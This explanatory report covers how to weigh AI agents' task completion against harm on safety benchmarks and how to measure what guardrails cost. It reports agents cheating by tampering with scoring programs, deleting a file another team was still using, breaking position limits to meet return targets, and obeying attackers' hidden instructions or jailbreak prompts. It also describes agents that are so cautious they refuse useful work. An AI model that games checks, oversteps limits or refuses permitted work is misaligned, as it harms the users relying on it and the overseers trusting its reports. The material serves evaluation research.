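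Preference studies have since become more common in the United States. *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss* (Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2025) used a discrete-choice study to inform decisions about artificial legs. The FDA's 2026 guidance, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, extends the use of such evidence from approval to other decisions, including enforcement. European regulators interviewed for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies in the Medical Product* said they don't often receive such studies.

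### Decision curve analysis

For a diagnostic test, the exchange rate is the number of false alarms worth accepting to find one case. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which compares tests at different exchange rates.

It starts from the lowest probability of disease, p, at which a doctor or patient would want treatment. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives what this threshold implies. Let G be the gain from treating a sick person and L the loss from treating a healthy one. Treatment is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. At the threshold they are equal:

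p × G = (1 − p) × L, and so L ÷ G = p ÷ (1 − p)

At p = 10% this is 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1/9, the rate of the doctor who accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer. The net benefit of a test for n people subtracts the false alarms at that rate:

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − false positives ÷ n × p ÷ (1 − p)

One of the FDA's hypothetical cases is a blood test meant to show which women with a suspicious mammogram need an immediate biopsy. In a study of 400 such women, 100 have cancer. The test flags 97 of them, along with 75 of the 300 without cancer. The table shows the net benefit per 100 women of using this test, biopsying everyone, or using a stricter test, invented for comparison, that flags 85 women with cancer and 15 without. The best option in each row is in bold.

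| p | False alarms that one cancer found is worth | Biopsy everyone | Blood test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | **24.2** | 24.1 | 21.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 16.7 | **22.2** | 20.8 |
| 25% | 3 | 0 | 18.0 | **20.0** |

When p is 10%, the blood test is as good as one that finds 22.2 cancers per 100 women with no false alarms. The stricter test is better when p exceeds about 17%, where finding one cancer is worth five false alarms. The stricter test is right for 92.5% of the women and the blood test for 80.5%, but these figures don't show that the better test depends on p, because they treat a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy as equally bad.

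In the FDA's hypothetical example, the agency might refuse to approve the blood test, partly because the maker hasn't compared the value of avoiding a biopsy with the harm of missing a cancer. The test spares 225 healthy women a biopsy and misses 3 cancers, so it avoids 75 biopsies per missed cancer. It is therefore better than biopsying everyone only for people who think a missed cancer is less than 75 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A missed cancer here is mostly a delayed diagnosis, because the women would have more tests a few months later. At the low end of the study's 95% confidence interval, the test would miss 8.5 cancers per 100 and avoid only about 26 biopsies per missed cancer.

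Analysts plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, so people don't have to agree on one value of p. If one option is best throughout the range, disagreement within it doesn't change the choice. But analysts need to justify the range. For a model that predicts bleeding after tonsil surgery, *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses thresholds from 5% to 20%. These lie above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%, but below the point where doing nothing would be unreasonable.

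### When false alarms cause missed emergencies

Like the cost function for collision warnings, decision curve analysis leaves out the effect of false alarms on trust. Hospital staff who hear many false alarms respond more slowly to real ones, which is called alarm fatigue. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (Bonafide et al., 2015) reports on 210 hours of video of 36 nurses, during which monitors sounded 5,070 alarms. The share of clinical alarms that required no action was 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward. Nurses responded more slowly when they had faced more of these alarms in the previous two hours.

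The researchers compared response times within each nurse's own record, so the result isn't just due to some nurses being slower than others. It could partly reflect busy shifts, which bring more alarms and leave less time to answer them. The study measured delays rather than injuries, but a late response to a child who has stopped breathing is dangerous.

Staff delays in responding to alarms can make a more sensitive monitor less safe overall, as can happen with warnings that pilots stop obeying. A monitor that disturbs staff more and helps fewer patients is worse however the hospital weighs disturbance against benefit to patients. To notice this, the hospital has to count the patients staff reach in time rather than the alarms that sound.

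### Applying these methods to an agent

The storage company could use a choice experiment to set an exchange rate between junk cleared and slide decks lost. Employees might choose between an agent that clears 90% of the junk and loses one deck a year, and an agent that clears 60% and loses one every ten years. After enough choices with different numbers, the company can estimate the rate and see how much employees disagree.

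The company should also write down its acceptance criteria before testing the agent. If the agent misses one, management could still approve it, as the FDA did with the Maestro, but would have to record its reasons and what further data it will collect. The comparison is imperfect because the company, unlike the FDA, profits from what it approves.

If employees approve deletions, the company should measure how many harmful deletions they still stop after a long series of prompts. The testers who approved commands for Anthropic's agent became much less vigilant after the first fifty.

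The role of consent in medical device regulation is harder to apply to AI agents. The FDA calls a risk unreasonable only if no set of reasonable patients would accept it for the benefit. It can therefore approve a device because a risk-tolerant minority wants it, and cautious patients can decline the surgery. Patients who choose an implant agree to the risk and get the benefit themselves, so the trade-off they are willing to make deserves great weight. An agent that cleans a company's shared folders acts for everyone who uses them. If the company adopts the setting that its most risk-tolerant employees prefer, their cautious colleagues can't opt out, and some of the harm may fall on outsiders who never chose the agent.

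The FDA also judges a device's benefits and risks for a stated use. The Maestro's approval covers adults in a certain weight range who have already failed at least one supervised weight-loss programme. A general-purpose agent may delete files one day and send invoices the next, and these jobs have different benefits and hazards. A company can get closer to the FDA's approach by approving the agent for one job at a time.

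The company should be even more cautious about adopting the FDA's treatment of evidence. The agency generally counts only risks supported by valid scientific evidence, not theoretical ones. That works reasonably well for devices because they fail in fairly predictable ways. For an agent that can run any command, the worst hazards may be ones that no test has yet produced, so the company should weigh those too.

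## Scoring task performance and hazard on one benchmark

A company that approves an agent for one job needs to know how much of the job the agent completes and how often it does harm. It should measure both in the same runs. If the completion rate comes from one test and the hazard rate from another, nobody can tell whether the harm happened in successful or failed runs.

Testers also need a rule for comparing agents that differ on both measures. Four rules are common, and those that rank the agents all imply an exchange rate between task performance and harm, even if nobody states it.

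### Two agents and four scoring rules

Suppose the storage company tests two clean-up agents on copies of the same 100 folders. For each folder, the company checks whether the agent cleared the junk and whether it deleted a file it should have kept.

| Outcome of the run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no harmful act | 70 | 67 |
| Completed, with a harmful act | 10 | 3 |
| Not completed, no harmful act | 20 | 30 |
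| Not completed, with a harmful act | 0 | 0 |

A completes 80% of its runs and commits a harmful act in 10%. B completes 70% and commits a harmful act in 3%.

The company could report the two scores separately. Neither agent would then rank first, because A completes more tasks and B does less harm. OS-Harm, a benchmark of 150 desktop tasks, scores both completion and harm on every task. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 15* explains that this ensures successful models stay useful as well as secure. Separate scores let readers decide openly how to weigh harm against completion. Someone who simply averages the scores unintentionally treats one harmful run as exactly as bad as one lost completion. A's runs are free of harm 90% of the time and B's 97%, so this weighting puts A ahead, with an average of 85% to B's 83.5%.

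Safe completion counts only runs that complete the task without breaking any safety condition. ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of web tasks, used this measure in 2024 and called it "completion under policy". A's safe completion rate is 70% and B's is 67%.

A weighted penalty subtracts w points for each harmful act:

score = completions − w × harmful acts

Over 100 runs, A scores 80 − 10w and B scores 70 − 3w, where the exchange rate w is the number of completions that one harmful act cancels. In these runs, replacing A with B gives up 10 completions to prevent 7 harmful acts, or about 1.43 completions per harmful act prevented. The scores are equal when w has that value, and B scores higher when w is larger. Anyone willing to give up two completions to prevent one harmful act should therefore choose B.

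In this example, safe completion gives the same scores as w = 1. A run that completes the task with a harmful act earns one point and loses one, so it scores zero, the same as a run in which the agent did nothing. Scoring the two runs equally may be fair if the harm is losing a slide deck that someone can remake in an afternoon, but it makes no sense if the harm is losing the only copy of a contract.

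The last option is to compare task performance at a fixed hazard rate. Suppose the company allows a harmful act in at most 5% of folders. B meets this limit, with 70 completions. A doesn't, unless the company adds a safeguard or gives A less work. Giving A half the folders would lower the hazard rate to 5% of all folders but cut completions to 40. Under this rule, the company will give up as many completions as it takes to meet the limit, but none to reduce harm further. If the limit were 10%, A would win with 80 completions to B's 70.

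| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 80% completed, 10% harmful | 70% completed, 3% harmful | Neither |
| Safe completion | 70 | 67 | A |
| Weighted penalty, w = 2 | 60 | 64 | B |
| Completions with at most 5% harmful | 40 | 70 | B |

The company could also use both agents. If it randomly assigns two-sevenths of the folders to A and the rest to B, the combined hazard rate is exactly 5% and the agents complete about 73% of the folders.

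A weighted penalty can show that neither agent is worth using. Using no agent scores zero, while A scores below zero once w exceeds 8, and B once w exceeds about 23. If the company would give up 50 cleared folders to save one file, w is 50, and it should leave the junk in place. A safe completion rate can't show this, because it is never negative.

The weight should also depend on severity. Suppose each of A's ten harmful acts destroys a slide deck and each of B's three destroys a contract. If the penalty is 0.5 per deck and 50 per contract, A scores 75 and B scores −80, so B is now a much worse choice despite its lower hazard rate.

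### Harm in runs that fail

Agents A and B commit harmful acts only in runs they complete. Safe completion does not count harm in failed runs, because those runs score zero anyway. The penalty for that harm is effectively w = 0.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve language models on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, where each model monitors the instruments and operates the systems while someone else flies. The 73 tasks include restarting the engine of a Cessna 172S in flight, and the 259 safety constraints come from the handbooks of two light aircraft. A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal and never breaks a constraint. If the model breaks one by changing a switch, the run fails even if the model later sets the switch back.

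The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs. (The models had no emergency checklist to consult, so they had to rely on what they already knew.) The next two had almost the same success rate:

| | gemini-3.5-flash | qwen3.7-max |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 59.4% | 58.9% |
| Runs with a safety violation | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| Safe but unsuccessful runs | 40.2% | 31.5% |

Each model had 219 runs, so one broke a constraint in about 1 run and the other in about 21. Their success rates barely differ, although success requires safety. Across all twelve models, 276 of the 296 runs with a violation also failed the task, so the safety condition changed the result of only 20 runs out of 2,628. Without it, the overall success rate would have been 39.7% instead of 39.0%. The combined score is a good measure of whether a model can carry out a procedure, but it poorly reflects how dangerous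 the model is. The difference in safety between the two models is visible only because Yuan and colleagues also publish the safety rate.

ShellBench, a much larger test of everyday work, shows the same pattern. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes 100 tasks modelled on more than 10 million requests to AI agents. An agent might have to reconcile receipts with a spreadsheet in a folder that also contains outdated records and phishing emails. Graders score 90 of the tasks using a total of 721 yes-or-no criteria, 381 of them about safety. A run on one of these tasks passes only if it meets every criterion for that task.

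The study released in November 2026 covered 53,100 runs by twelve models. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) gives 2,589 safety failures among the 26,151 runs that met the correctness requirements, and 8,340 among all runs. Subtraction fills in the other outcomes:

| | No safety failure | Safety failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 23,562 | 2,589 |
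| Not correct | 21,198 | 5,751 |

About 69% of the unsafe runs were also incorrect. The safe completion rate of 44.4% doesn't account for the harm in those runs, because they would count as failures even if they were safe. Subtracting one completion for every unsafe run would lower the score to 33.5%.

Safety failures were also more than twice as common in incorrect runs (21.3%) as in correct ones (9.9%). Some of the hazard may come from agents misunderstanding the work, in which case better models could reduce it without loss of task performance. But 2,589 runs were correct and still unsafe, and getting better at the task would not have made them safe.

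### What counts as a failure

A score that requires an agent to meet every criterion gives each criterion the same weight. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) extended the study to 19 models and 84,600 runs by December. One task is to choose a restaurant for a group. The agent picked the right one in 828 of 846 runs, but only 220 runs passed, and 518 failed solely because the answer didn't name the files that supported it. In a freight-invoice task in the November data, 214 of 531 runs failed a safety requirement about payments, including some that recommended paying the same invoice twice. Omitting a file name and recommending a double payment each lose an agent one pass, so a company should find out which criteria an agent fails and drop any that the company doesn't care about.

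ShellBench's safety failures also include omissions. In one example reported by EconoTimes, graders marked an agent unsafe because it hadn't arranged a child's school pickup. A parent would surely agree, but an omission differs from an action that breaks a safety condition. An incapable agent scores badly on both task performance and safety if testers count omissions as harm, but it can look very safe if they don't.

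The grading is imperfect. The language model that graded most tasks agreed with human graders on 89.9% of 278 decisions. When it graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six got both a pass and a fail.

In the December results from Koc and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate (62.5%), just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%). Each figure is an average over five harnesses, the programs a model uses to read files and take actions. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of its runs in one harness and 53.2% in another. Among the five best models, the typical gap between harnesses was 9.6 percentage points, larger than the typical gap of 7.9 between models. The storage company should therefore test a model in the harness it will use.

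### A pass mark for every skill

Trainee air traffic controllers in Britain can't make up for unsafe work by being efficient. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the trainees' regulated assessment for AI agents and tried it on two prototypes, neither of which is a language model. One follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and the other searches for the best set of flight paths.

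Each agent controls simulated traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers haven't seen. An instructor watches, grades each competency on a four-point scale and writes a report that justifies the grades. A certified assessor then considers all the reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. For the agents, the assessment covers safety, controlling, planning and coordination, but not communication or human factors.

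This sets fixed limits for both performance and harm. If the storage company required at least 75% completion and at most 5% harmful runs, A would fail on safety and B on performance, and the company would have to look for another agent. Pass marks are useful for deciding whether to approve an agent, but they don't help the company choose between two agents that both pass.

Instructors grade technique as well as outcomes. Aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and trainees learn to give instructions that would keep them apart even if the controller issued no more. An instructor can mark down an agent that leaves two aircraft on crossing paths and separates them at the last moment, even though they never come closer than the minimum distance. The storage company could likewise mark down an agent that deletes a file without looking for a second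 copy, even when the file turns out to be junk. Dangerous habits are usually more common than accidents, so the company would learn more from each run by grading technique too.

This method's weakness is that it depends on judgement. There is no absolute standard for a passing grade. A small isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may. To see whether instructors grade consistently, the researchers had at least seven of them independently assess each of 19 scenarios, which mixed runs by agents with runs by human trainees.

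### Caution, refusal and incapacity

An agent can avoid harm for different reasons. Suppose three agents are asked to clear junk files out of an archive. The first refuses to delete anything, the second can't work out how to open the archive, and the third deletes the junk but leaves the contracts for an employee to handle. All three have a hazard rate of 0%, but only the third is useful. The second is safe only because it is incapable, so a better model in its place could cause harm.

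On AgentHarm, an early benchmark, it is particularly easy to mistake inability for safety. It measures how often agents carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud, when a user requests them, so an agent too weak to finish a fraud can look as safe as one that refuses. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 48% to 55% of these tasks in the original study, and 73% when the testers added a standard prompt designed to defeat its safety training. AgentDojo, from the same period, measures both task performance and hazard. It sets 97 legitimate tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and testers record whether the agent completes them and whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material.

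Those early results no longer describe the leading models. The security company Gray Swan publishes newer results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In Gray Swan's public competition in November, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and in 11.4% against the least resistant. The competition differs too much from AgentHarm for anyone to calculate the improvement.

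The tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which is close to the accident the storage company fears.

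| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Chance could explain the gap between the top two agents, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and the bottom. These figures measure only hazard, so an agent that gave up on every task would score a perfect 0%. GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't give up on everything, since it passed 58.8% of its runs on ShellBench. But ShellBench uses different tasks, so the agent's pass rate and hazard rate can't be combined to show how much honest work it does for each time it cheats.

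Control tasks can separate caution from excessive caution. In each *ManagerBench* scenario, a manager must choose between an action that achieves an operational goal but harms people and a safe action that achieves less. A parallel control set offers the same kind of choice, but only objects can be harmed. For instance, a faster warehouse schedule might injure workers in the main set and scratch furniture in the control set. A model that picks the slower schedule in both sets gives up performance in the control set without protecting anyone.

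Many leading models consistently chose the harmful option, while others avoided harm but became too cautious to be effective. The models' harm ratings matched people's, so *ManagerBench* attributes the bad choices to the models' priorities rather than to a failure to recognise harm.

The control set also builds in a trade-off between task performance and hazard reduction, because it treats protecting objects at the expense of the goal as a fault. That is reasonable when the risk is scratched furniture, but wrong when it is the loss of signed contracts. The storage company would do better to make control folders that contain only junk, with some files named like contracts. A sensibly cautious agent would look inside the files and then delete them, while an agent that refuses or can't do the work would leave them untouched.

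Testers should also record whether the agent ever reached the dangerous step. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested three agents for the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes in June 2026. The agents did 12 routine tasks, such as preparing files for new employees, in which they could leak private information. One safety criterion might be that an email doesn't reveal someone's health record, but meeting it means little if the agent never sent the email. The testers marked such criteria "not applicable", left them out of the safety score and counted them separately. If an agent has a high safety score but many of these marks, it seldom faced the hazard. None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios.

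### Harmful acts per what?

Leaving out runs that never reach the hazard changes the hazard rate, and it can change which agent looks safer. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, calculated unsafe behaviour only over the runs in which an agent reached the hazard. Multiplying by the share of runs that got that far gives the rate over all runs. The models are from 2025, but the arithmetic applies to any model:

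| Model | Never reached the hazard | Unsafe, of runs that reached it | Unsafe, of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 52.6% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 62.8% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 looks safer than DeepSeek-R1 among runs that reached the hazard, but DeepSeek-R1 looks slightly safer among all runs because it more often failed before reaching the hazard. A company that wants to predict losses from its current agent needs the rate of unsafe behavior over all runs. If it plans to upgrade to a more capable model, the rate among runs that reached the hazard is more useful, because the new model will reach the hazard more often.

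Neither rate applies directly to ordinary work, because testers deliberately put a hazard in every task. Suppose only one in 100 of the storage company's real folders contains a file that agents are likely to delete wrongly. If A and B behave as they did in the test, B still completes 10 fewer tasks than A per 100 folders but prevents only 0.07 harmful acts. The break-even exchange rate rises from 1.43 to about 143 completions per harmful act, so A is the better choice for anyone unwilling to give up that many completions to prevent one harmful act.

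*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduces EconSafeBench, which has 828 cases in which agents trade, set wages or give financial advice. It divides violations by the number of actions the agents took and reports cases without an action separately, so an agent can't lower its violation rate by doing nothing. The rates for eight models ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for a small version of Qwen. To predict the number of violations, a company would also have to know how often the agent acts.

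Averages over different situations can mislead as well. In one group of EconSafeBench cases, an agent manages investments and must keep each position below a limit. When the user told the agent to exceed the limit, none of the eight models did. When the agent only had a target for returns, two of the models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of cases. Averaging the two situations would give these models rates of about 46% and 47%, far from their rates in either situation. A test that contained only explicit requests to break the rule would have shown no violations. The storage company could easily make this mistake by testing only whether its agent refuses requests to delete contracts, when the more likely danger is that the agent deletes them to meet a target for freed space.

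Attack success can be measured per attempt or per attacker. In Gray Swan's November competition, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. The per-attacker rate is more relevant to a company worried about one determined attacker.

Retrying helps an agent finish a task but also gives it more chances to do harm. GPT-6 Astra completed 75.1% of ShellBench tasks at least once in three tries, but only 48.8% in all three. At agent A's hazard rate of 10% per run, the chance of at least one harmful act in three independent tries is 27%. Testers who report the best of three tries for task performance should also report the worst of three for safety.

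### Do safety benchmarks rank models alike?

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents and then ran twelve models on four of them in May 2026. The four cover harmful requests, hidden instructions from attackers, and agents that break constraints to reach a goal. To see whether the benchmarks' rankings agreed, the researchers used Kendall's W, which is calculated by adding up each model's ranks and measuring how far the totals spread out. W would be 1 if all four benchmarks ranked the models identically, giving totals from 4 to 48, and 0 if the ranks cancelled out completely, giving every model a total of 26.

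W was 0.10. Four random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so there was no sign of agreement. Random rankings would agree at least this well about 94% of the time (p = 0.94).

Good benchmarks can rank the same model differently if they test different hazards, because a model may resist attackers well and still cut corners to meet a target. On EconSafeBench, for example, GLM-5 had the lowest overall violation rate of the eight models and never discriminated in the cases testing for it, but it misused private information in 41.7% of the privacy cases, the worst result of the eight.

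Differences in method probably contribute too. Li and colleagues point out that benchmarks use incompatible measures and often score safety without task performance, so a weak agent may do well on one and badly on another. Whatever the causes, ranking high on one safety benchmark is little reason to expect an agent to rank high on another. The storage company should choose a benchmark with hazards like those in its own clean-up job, or build one from copies of its own folders.

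It can then compare the agents at its own exchange rate, and may not need an exact figure. On folders like those in the test, B is better than both A and no agent at every w from 1.5 to 23, so managers who disagree about whether saving a file is worth 3 completions or 20 would still choose B.

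## Finding what each safeguard costs in task performance

Suppose the storage company chooses agent B and then considers adding a check to B's deletions. To measure how much the check lowers B's task performance, the company has to run B on the same folders twice, once with the check and once without it. Comparing B with A wouldn't isolate the check's effect, because the two agents differ in much more than caution.

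### Changing one thing at a time

Testers should run the agent with and without the safeguard and keep everything else the same, including the model version, instructions, tools and number of steps allowed. In both sets of runs, they record which tasks the agent completed and where it did something harmful. They also record how often harmless actions were blocked, how long the runs took and how many tokens (the fragments of text that model providers bill for) they used.

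Say the company runs B on 200 folders both ways and gets these results:

| | Completed with the check | Not completed with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without the check | 150 | 10 |
| Not completed without the check | 6 | 34 |

Completions fall from 160 to 156. The loss of four is the difference between ten folders that went worse with the check and six that went better. If the check had no effect on completion, each of those 16 folders would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Sixteen tosses split at least as unevenly as ten to six about 45% of the time, so the company can't yet tell whether the check costs any completions at all. (Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.)

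If harmful acts fall from eight to two, the best estimate of the measured loss is 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67 completions per harmful act prevented. The true figure could be anything from a small gain to a loss of about two completions.

Agents rarely do exactly the same thing twice, so the results for some folders would change even if no check were added. Running B a second time without the check shows how many folders change this way.

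An easy first step is to have the check record what it would have stopped, but not stop anything. This shows how many false blocks and missed hazards to expect in real work. It can't show how many fewer tasks the agent would complete with the check turned on, because the agent never receives a refusal and so never looks for another way to finish.

### Fixed rules on tools

The simplest safeguard is ordinary code that blocks a tool call unless certain conditions hold. For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer asking. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules symbolic guardrails and tests them on three benchmarks. The agents without guardrails had the same rules in their written instructions.

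| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Completed without guardrails | Completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | At least 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car voice assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

No run with the guardrails broke an enforceable rule, because the code refuses every call that it would count as a violation. This result is not evidence of whether the agent followed rules that code can't enforce, such as a ban on making up information. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements they examined.

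Completion rose in every comparison. Chance could explain the gains in the airline tests, which had only 50 tasks, but probably not those in the other two. In the car test, the agent with the safeguard completed 13 more of the 100 tasks and had 21 fewer runs with a violation, a gain of about 0.6 completions for each violating run prevented. A safeguard that improves both measures is worth using however much completions matter relative to violations.

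Hong and colleagues suggest this happens because a refused call returns a message explaining which rule it broke, and the agent then tries something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result. Some of the airline customers also ask for refunds they aren't entitled to, so doing the task correctly can mean refusing.

When the guardrails were added, six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools also began requiring extra information from the agent, such as a customer's ID. Changes to tools can affect completion by themselves. When the researchers replaced two general medical tools with eight specific ones and added no guardrails, completion fell from 64% to 59%. With guardrails, completion was only three points higher than with the original two tools, a difference that could be due to chance. The car assistant's tools needed no extra information, so its result is the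 best evidence that the guardrails themselves helped.

All three agents have a narrow job and a short list of tools. The storage company's agent does too, and code can enforce the rule "delete a file only if a second copy exists." A general-purpose agent that can run any command would need far more rules, and nobody could list them all in advance.

### Checks that use a model

Some rules require judgement, so developers use a second model to check the agent's actions. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested such a check on 45 desktop tasks. Each task contains something the agent should leave alone. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also holds the history of other sites. The checking model receives the instruction, the screen and the proposed action. If it blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the run ends after three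 blocked proposals at the same point.

| Outcome | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped by the check | 0 | 2 (4.4%) |

Only three tasks changed. The check made one unsafe run safe, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one good run. If every completion counts, the check lost two completions and prevented two harmful acts, or one completion lost for each act prevented. If only safe completions count, it lost none overall. The unsafe run that the check stopped was a completion, but perhaps not one worth having, so the company should decide how to count such runs before it sees the results. Neither figure is reliable with only three changed tasks.

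This check would have looked much better if it had been tested on isolated actions. It correctly classified 79.9% of 324 such actions, including all 49 from ordinary desktop tasks but only half of the 58 from the hazardous tasks.

A more elaborate check predicts what an action would lead to and blocks the action if the predicted outcome would break a rule. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added such a check to four models doing digital office work. Safety adherence and task completion are both scores from 0 to 100.

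| Model | Change in safety adherence | Change in task completion | Completion points lost per adherence point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.29 | −1.22 | 0.15 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +2.69 | +0.09 | None |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.09 | −8.43 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +5.78 | −4.66 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.6-Terra lost 4.66 points of completion and gained 5.78 points of adherence, or about 0.81 points lost per point gained. This ratio doesn't measure tasks lost per harm prevented, because neither score counts events. The adherence score subtracts penalties for crossing limits on tools, files and the flow of information, and it caps the total penalty of each type. The completion score gives partial credit. A gain of 5.78 points in adherence could therefore mean a few fewer grave violations or many fewer trivial ones. To calculate tasks lost per harm prevented, testers would have to count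 the tasks that the agent no longer completed and the harmful acts of each severity that it no longer committed.

The check increased token use far more than it affected completion. Average use rose from about 135,000 tokens per task to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many. Zhao and colleagues also tried letting the agent decide when to ask for a prediction, which roughly doubled token use. For GPT-5.6-Terra, this optional version scored worse than the compulsory one on both adherence and completion, so its only advantage was using fewer tokens.

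The same study shows that a check can improve a safety score without any useful judgement. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. When the researchers replaced the predictions for Qwen with irrelevant text, adherence rose by another 3.46 points and completion fell by 10.49. When they reversed the predictions, adherence reached 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7.

Medical trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a sham treatment, as the Maestro trial did. Testers could give the agent a dummy check that randomly blocks the same share of actions as the real one. If the real check prevents no more harm than the dummy, choosing which actions to block adds no protection, and the company could reduce harm by the same amount by giving the agent less work.

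### Rewriting answers or checking actions

A safeguard can also change what the agent produces. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) used their own company's product to test two ways of revising chatbot answers. A separate safety-trained model used criticism of 426 answers that had scored poorly for qualities such as safety, privacy and fairness to rewrite them. After rewriting, 96.9% passed, but their average usefulness, as rated by another model on a scale from 1 to 5, fell 22.3%, from 4.70 to 3.65. When the original model revised its own answers using the same criticism, usefulness didn't fall, but only 60.3% passed.

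The safeguard rewrote only one answer in ten, since the other 3,850 had already passed, so the average loss over all answers is about 0.1 points. A company needs that average to compare this safeguard with others, but a user who receives a rewritten answer experiences the full loss.

In the paper's agent tests, a safeguard checked each tool call before it ran and let the agent revise its plan after a block. Over 1,600 runs, unsafe actions fell from 10.6% to 7.1%, and task completion went from 70.2% to 71.3%. (A chart in the paper instead shows completion at 34–38%, also nearly unchanged.) False blocks were rare, at 1.7%.

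Checking actions probably lowers task completion less than rewriting does, because it leaves every permitted action unchanged. But a test that finds no loss can still miss a small one. With 1,600 runs in each group, chance could easily move the completion rate by three points, so the true effect could be a loss of about two points. That would be about 33 completions lost and about 56 unsafe runs prevented, or about 0.6 completions lost per unsafe run prevented.

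The average also hides large differences between models. The check cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's unsafe rate from 9.6% to 4.0%, but cut GPT-5.3's only from 16.8% to 14.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with a cheaper check that read only its text, which cut its unsafe rate from 8.0% to 2.4%. The storage company can't assume that a check tested on another model will work equally well on its own model.

### Instructions and training

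Adding a safety warning to an agent's instructions requires almost no extra computing, but it could make the agent too cautious. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LPS-BENCH* on 56 harmless tasks, which they made by removing the hazards from a safety benchmark.

| Model | Completed without the warning | Completed with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32 | 29 |
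| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 | 36 |

With warnings, the four models' task completion rates changed by between −8.9 and +3.6 percentage points. Together the models completed six fewer tasks out of 224, a difference too small to show that warnings generally reduce performance. These models are old and fairly weak, so the result may not apply to current ones.

On the hazardous tasks, warnings improved safety only modestly and not for every model. Measuring the performance loss and the safety gain on separate tasks lets a company weight the two results by how often hazards occur in its own work.

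Training changes the model itself, so it adds no check to each action. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSearch*, trained small models to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One version earned points only for correct answers. Another also earned points for safe, helpful responses to dangerous requests and for harmless search queries. These are the results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters:

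| Measure | Trained for correct answers only | Trained for safety as well |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain dangerous requests (StrongREJECT) | 36.3% | 3.3% |
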